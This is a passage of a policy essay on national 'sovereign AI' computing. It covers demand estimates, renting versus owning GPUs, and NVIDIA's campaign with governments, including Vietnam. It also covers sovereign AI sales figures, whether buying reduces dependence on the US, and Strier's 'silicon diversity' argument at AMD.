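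A government also has to know how much to build, and estimates of demand vary widely. A UNDP-led coalition has documented demand for 7 million GPU-hours of model training in Africa, according to Manouan and colleagues. About 800 chips running constantly could supply that in one year. Cassava Technologies, an African company working with NVIDIA, plans up to 12,000 chips across the continent and told the *New York Times* that its data centres would meet only 10 to 20 percent of the region's demand, which implies a need for 60,000 to 120,000 chips. A ministry that relied on Cassava's estimate would plan for roughly a hundred times as many chips as one that relied on the coalition's. Actual demand is probably between the two, since the coalition's figure leaves out inference and Cassava has capacity to sell.

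With uncertainty that large, it seems sensible to rent first and build once there are enough regular users. Manouan and colleagues recommend a mixture of rented and local machines, introduced in stages. The usual objection is that renting gives foreigners control over both price and access. Velasco and Adan (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, warn that poorer countries face barriers that could lock them into technological dependency. Having to pay bills in dollars is one form of this dependency. Losing access is a more serious worry, because a foreign provider can close an account, or its government can order it to, much faster than a customer can build a replacement.

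According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the US government strengthened fears abroad that it holds a "kill switch" when it blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. The block applied to a model rather than the machines that run it, so a country with its own data centre would still have lost access to Fable. It could, however, have kept running any model whose weights it had already downloaded.

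Even if a country owns its machines, foreign governments can still restrict its purchases of new ones. Kenya's president visited Washington for a state dinner in 2024, and several months later the United States left Kenya off its list of countries with open access to advanced chips. Chips a country already owns keep working after such a decision, which is an advantage over renting, but they age quickly and replacements come from the same few suppliers.

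Some policy researchers have therefore given up on full self-sufficiency. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps what it depends on, spreads its purchases among suppliers and insists on technical standards that let it switch providers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* similarly defines sovereignty as having real choices of infrastructure, models and partners. For a small country, this might mean contracts with two cloud companies from different countries and a modest domestic computing system for work that cannot be interrupted. This would cost far less than a national AI factory, but the government would need officials who understand the contracts, and most large providers are still American or Chinese.

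## The record with governments: NVIDIA's campaign, Vietnam and the objection about dependence

NVIDIA has been giving governments more ambitious advice than this since late 2023. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, began saying at that time that every country should have its own AI system, trained on domestic data and built with local infrastructure, according to The Economist's *Nvidia's lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments*. Strier's AI Nations programme was about four years old by then. The episode notes for his Beyond CUDA interview list "ChatGPT hits; Jensen pivots" straight after the launch of AI Nations, so Strier seems to think that Huang took up the idea once ChatGPT had shown how big the market could be. The dates fit this reading, but a chapter heading is weak evidence for it.

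### Huang's campaign

Huang made his best-known speech on the subject in February 2024 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, which drew more than 4,000 delegates from 150 countries. He said that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. In *NVIDIA CEO*, the company's report of the event, Caulfield writes that Huang had met leaders in Canada, France, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam over the previous six months. On the day of the speech, a subsidiary of Dubai's electricity and water authority announced that it would build a data centre with NVIDIA.

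Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked Huang what he would do if he led a developing country. Huang recommended building infrastructure and said, "It's not that costly, it is also not that hard." He said he would start by putting the country's language and cultural data into its own large language model.

He gave no price, and whether he was right depends on what the country builds. Adapting an existing open model to a national language can be fairly cheap, and a South African team built its own compact model, InkubaLM. Training a leading model from scratch is far more expensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and newer models cost more. Infrastructure is expensive too. At up to $40,000 a chip, a cluster of a thousand could cost $40 million, not including the building or electricity. That sum would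 be minor for France but significant for a low-income country.

NVIDIA set out its definition of sovereign AI in a blog post on 28 February 2024, according to DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap*. The English version now credits Angie Lee, but the Portuguese version appears on Strier's author page on NVIDIA's Brazilian blog. The post, *What Is Sovereign AI?*, describes projects in France, Italy, India, Japan and Singapore, most of them built on NVIDIA hardware. The Swiss government would indirectly own most of the Italian computer, because it is the majority owner of Swisscom, which owns Fastweb, the company building the machine.

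The campaign put much more weight on ownership than Strier had in 2021, when he and Mishra recommended a mixture of rented and state-controlled computing. NVIDIA has been more modest with investors. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, predicted in NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that every country would build and operate "some parts" of its AI infrastructure, which is consistent with what Mishra and Strier recommended.

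In July 2026 NVIDIA restated its advice in *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities*. The text reuses much of the 2024 post but drops the word "sovereign". It lists five ingredients of a national AI strategy:

- an "AI imperative", meaning the case for domestic AI on grounds of growth, security, culture and innovation
- a workforce with AI skills, and basic AI literacy across the population
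- models trained or fine-tuned on local data, running on local infrastructure and "subject only to local laws"
- a local network of investors, developers, scientists and customers
- AI factories that are "locally owned, operated and governed"

NVIDIA's list of five ingredients doesn't use the word, but its demand for ownership is, if anything, stricter. The list still includes skills, as the 2021 essay did, but it leaves out an inventory of the computing a country already has and an estimate of how much it needs. Strier had told governments to begin with those two steps, and a government that began with NVIDIA's list could order an AI factory without taking either.

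### Vietnam from 2023 to 2026

Huang visited Vietnam in December 2023 and said NVIDIA planned to establish a legal entity there, attract talent from around the world and make the country its "second home". Vietnam Investment Review also quotes him as hoping to make Vietnam "a major production and innovation centre" for the company's AI. These were statements of intent and did not bind either side.

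Strier led a follow-up delegation to Vietnam from 22 to 26 April 2024. Anh Minh (2024), in *US chip giant Nvidia delegation discusses AI, semiconductor cooperation with Vietnam*, reports that he met the planning and investment minister, Nguyen Chi Dung, in Hanoi. The minister briefed him on Vietnam's plans for semiconductors and AI, workforce training and high-tech investment. The delegation was to assess the conditions for three projects: a centre for AI research and training, a supercomputer, and moving part of NVIDIA's GPU production to Vietnam. It also had four sessions scheduled in Ho Chi Minh City, with the high-tech park, the national university, the technology company CMC and the city government.

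The agenda shows that each side was trying to persuade the other. A supercomputer would bring NVIDIA revenue, and a research centre or a production line would bring Vietnam jobs and foreign investment. The critics' picture of a chip company talking a passive ministry into a purchase doesn't fit this visit very well.

On 23 April, while Strier was in Vietnam, the local IT firm FPT signed a partnership with NVIDIA to offer AI and cloud services, including GPU infrastructure. No account of the deal credits him with it, though the timing suggests he may have been involved.

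The most concrete result came in December 2024, three months after Strier had left for AMD. Huang met Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh in Hanoi, and NVIDIA signed an agreement to open its first research and development centre in Vietnam, focused on software. Salian, in *Thailand and Vietnam Embrace Sovereign AI to Drive Economic Growth*, also reports that NVIDIA had bought VinBrain, a Hanoi company that applies AI to medical diagnosis. A research centre had been on Strier's agenda in April, so his visit may have helped prepare the agreement. NVIDIA's account of the agreement does not mention the supercomputer or the move of GPU production.

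On 20 August 2026 NVIDIA's regional head, Vikram Rao, brought four proposals to Vietnam's science and technology minister, Vu Hai Quan. The ministry's *NVIDIA proposes four strategic pillars for cooperation with Viet Nam* (2026) lists them as locally owned language models, more AI infrastructure, training and support for start-ups, and help for Vietnamese AI companies in reaching foreign markets. The minister told his staff to work with NVIDIA on an action plan with tasks, resources and a timetable, so after nearly three years the two sides were about to start planning again. The ministry's account does not mention the research centre, and it is unclear how much NVIDIA has built of what it agreed to in 2024.

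NVIDIA told the minister that Vietnam had about 10,000 to 15,000 GPUs, compared with 50,000 to 60,000 in South Korea, which plans to reach 200,000 to 250,000 within five years. It then recommended a national strategy to expand AI computing capacity. This follows the order of Strier's three questions, but NVIDIA, which sells GPUs, answered all three itself.

How far Vietnam trails South Korea depends on the measure. At the midpoints of NVIDIA's ranges, South Korea has 4.4 times as many GPUs as Vietnam, but its economy is nearly four times as large. Kress had told investors in February that countries spend on AI in proportion to their output, and by that measure Vietnam was only slightly behind. Per person, the gap is about twice as wide as in the raw figures, because Vietnam has roughly twice South Korea's population. Neither comparison accounts for what the GPUs are for or whether they are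 new. A ministry could reasonably ask for a few months' usage data from the existing machines before planning for more.

### What the sales figures show

In May 2024 NVIDIA said it expected sovereign AI to bring in almost $10 billion that year, up from nothing the year before, Fitch and Schechner (2024) reported in *Nvidia's New Sales Booster* for *The Wall Street Journal*. Several public supercomputers already ran on NVIDIA's chips, so the zero probably means that the company had only just begun to count sales to public bodies as sovereign AI.

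NVIDIA said its sovereign AI revenue more than tripled to over $30 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. That was about 15 percent of its data centre revenue of $194 billion. The main customers were based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, not in the developing countries that Al Olama had asked about in Dubai. All five countries are rich, and four of them had a big commercial cloud market long before Huang's campaign.

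"Customers based in" a country can also be private companies rather than its government. Nebius, for example, is a commercial cloud company based in the Netherlands that buys NVIDIA chips in bulk and rents them out internationally. NVIDIA has not named the customers behind the $30 billion, but if they include companies like Nebius, part of that total has little to do with any national plan.

More recent figures are harder to interpret because NVIDIA now reports sovereign sales as part of a wider segment. In August 2026 Kress described that segment as "spanning sovereign, regional NeoClouds, enterprise edge and air-gap data centers" and expected it to make up about half of the data centre business, according to Fortune (2026). (Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.) The segment brought in $47.5 billion in the quarter to 25 October, up 195 percent in a year,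 according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) noted that these were NVIDIA's first results since Huang stepped down, with Kress as interim chief executive.

The investment bank Jefferies estimated in 2025 that government projects could bring NVIDIA a total of about $200 billion "over the coming years". The Economist pointed out that these sales are also a hedge for NVIDIA, because its biggest customers, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, are developing their own chips.

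All this is good evidence that Huang's campaign found willing buyers, or at least that it came when they were ready to buy. It is little help in judging whether the public got its money's worth, because NVIDIA earns the same revenue from the chips whether they are used or sit idle. Judging the benefit would require knowing how heavily the machines are used, what people have done with them, and what the same work would have cost on a rented system.

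The most precise of the results in NVIDIA's July 2026 text is from France's economy and finance ministry, where AI agents from ThinkDeep cut document searches from two days to two minutes and saved €2 million for 10,000 employees. That comes to €200 per employee, over a period NVIDIA doesn't give. The saving is real if the figures are right, but searching documents takes little computing, and a ministry could do it without a national AI factory.

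### Whether the buyer becomes less dependent

ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, describes sovereign AI as a publicly funded sales channel for GPUs. It argues that a government gains control over how it fine-tunes a model but still depends on foreigners for all the underlying technology. The Economist similarly concluded that buying a national system does little to reduce a country's dependence on the United States, because NVIDIA makes about 90 percent of the AI chips on the open market, its only serious rival is also American, and two more American companies, Dell and Supermicro, build most of the servers.

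DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, the think tank that published Strier's essay, fears that the language of sovereignty will help governments that want more control over their citizens. A state that keeps data inside its borders might increase surveillance to enforce the rule, or train the national model to repeat the official view. DFRLab and *The Economist*, which thinks sovereign AI gives states too little control, can both be right, because a government can tightly control its citizens' data while depending completely on a foreign supplier for chips.

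Readers can check the dependence objection piece by piece against one of Lee's examples. In early 2024 the French cloud company Scaleway was building a cluster of 127 NVIDIA DGX H100 systems, each with eight GPUs, for a total of 1,016 GPUs.

| Part of the system | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Location | France |
| Ownership | Scaleway, a subsidiary of France's iliad Group |
| Data | Scaleway and its customers, under French and EU law |
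| Chips and the network between them | NVIDIA designs and supplies both |
| Software for running AI work | NVIDIA supplies it with the systems |
| Permission to export replacements | The US government |

ICTworks is wrong about the first three rows, at least in this case. It expects sovereign models to run in foreign data centres and on foreign cloud platforms, and Scaleway's cluster is neither. The difference has practical consequences. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from American companies even when the servers are in France. A French hospital that uses Scaleway is much less exposed to that than one that uses Amazon. Nor can an American cloud company close the hospital's account. (The owner is a private company, however, so the French state would have to regulate Scaleway or pay it, like any other customer, to get what it wants.)

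The critics are right about the last three rows. If the United States stopped exports to France, the 1,016 GPUs would keep working, but Scaleway could not replace or add to them. If NVIDIA stopped supporting the software, the cluster would probably run for some time, with growing security and compatibility problems. Neither is likely for a close ally like France, but Washington does decide on exports case by case. In February 2026 NVIDIA reported that the US government had approved only small amounts of its H200 chips for customers in China. NVIDIA describes a national model as "subject only to local laws", but the chips that model runs on are also subject to US export controls.

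So the objection is correct that the purchase replaces one dependence with another, but the second takes effect more slowly, which gives the government some time to find an alternative, if one exists. That time is worth paying for where an interruption would be dangerous, but probably not worth much to a university department that could wait a month.

*The Economist* also raises cost, arguing that the American cloud giants could probably keep data safe and give researchers access more efficiently, partly because they are big enough to bargain with NVIDIA. NVIDIA's gross margin of about 75 percent leaves room to negotiate, but a country that orders a thousand chips has little bargaining power. Amazon and Microsoft already offer "sovereign clouds" with local infrastructure and tighter data controls. Kevin Xu of the hedge fund Interconnected Capital warned in the same article that many national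 projects could turn out "more like a palace than a factory".

The objection about dependence has good replies, though they support smaller projects than Huang described. Nadia Carlsten, who runs the company behind Denmark's national AI supercomputer, Gefion, says small companies and research institutes are "always at the back of the line" for commercial computing. Gefion gives them more reliable access, and they have used it for drug discovery and weather forecasting. India's government worries that models trained mostly on English text will not reflect its languages and values, and a local model can help with that even on imported chips.

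NVIDIA did not invent the fear of being cut off, either. DFRLab itself accepts that calls for digital sovereignty come from real concerns that the United States could unilaterally shut down critical infrastructure. Pablo Chavez, a former policy executive at Google and Microsoft, told Fitch and Schechner that governments were anxious about generative AI and wanted more influence "this time around". Huang's campaign offered these governments a product to buy, but it's hard to believe that his speeches alone account for over $30 billion a year.

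### Strier's argument at AMD

At AMD, Strier has made part of the critics' argument himself. In a keynote to American government contractors, reported in ExecutiveBiz's *AI Sovereignty Is Key to National Security, Says AMD Global AI Leader*, he argued that a country should have "silicon diversity", meaning chips and systems from several suppliers. "You do not want to lock in your future to one platform," he said, adding that a country that did so would not be resilient. He also recommended open architectures, which let an operator combine equipment from different companies.

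In the 2021 essay, resilience meant a continuity plan and perhaps a reserve of computing. Strier now extends it to the choice of chip maker. In doing so, he concedes a weakness in what he used to sell, since most of the governments he advised at NVIDIA would have relied on a single platform, NVIDIA's.

The rest of his argument has hardly changed. He told the contractors that just 34 countries have all the world's supercomputing capability, up from 31 in his earlier count, and that governments "have to build supercomputers". He predicted 10,000 times more computing capacity than today. But he added that more data centres alone would not meet the demand and that countries would need the energy to run them.

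His new argument is also AMD's sales pitch. AMD's *Building Europe’s Sovereign AI Future* offers "freedom from vendor lock-in", and its *Open Ecosystems* says that open systems protect buyers against supply disruptions. As the smaller supplier, AMD gains whenever a government decides that it must have two. NVIDIA keeps its customers partly through CUDA, the software for which programmers have written most AI code. AMD's rival software, ROCm, is open source, so a government that insists on open software removes one of the main reasons not to buy from AMD.

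The advice is still sound, within limits. A second supplier protects a country if the first raises its prices, runs short of chips or stops supporting its software. It doesn't protect against an American export ban, because AMD is American too, or against an interruption in Taiwan, where TSMC makes both companies' most advanced chips. The critics mainly objected to dependence on the United States, and Strier hasn't conceded that point.

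Buying from two suppliers also has drawbacks for a small country. If it can afford a thousand chips and splits the order, it gets two clusters of five hundred, each too small to train a model that needs all thousand, and its engineers have to maintain two sets of software. It might do better to buy one cluster and require publicly funded code to run on the competitor's chips as well. The government could then change supplier when the machines wear out, whether it had bought them from NVIDIA or AMD.
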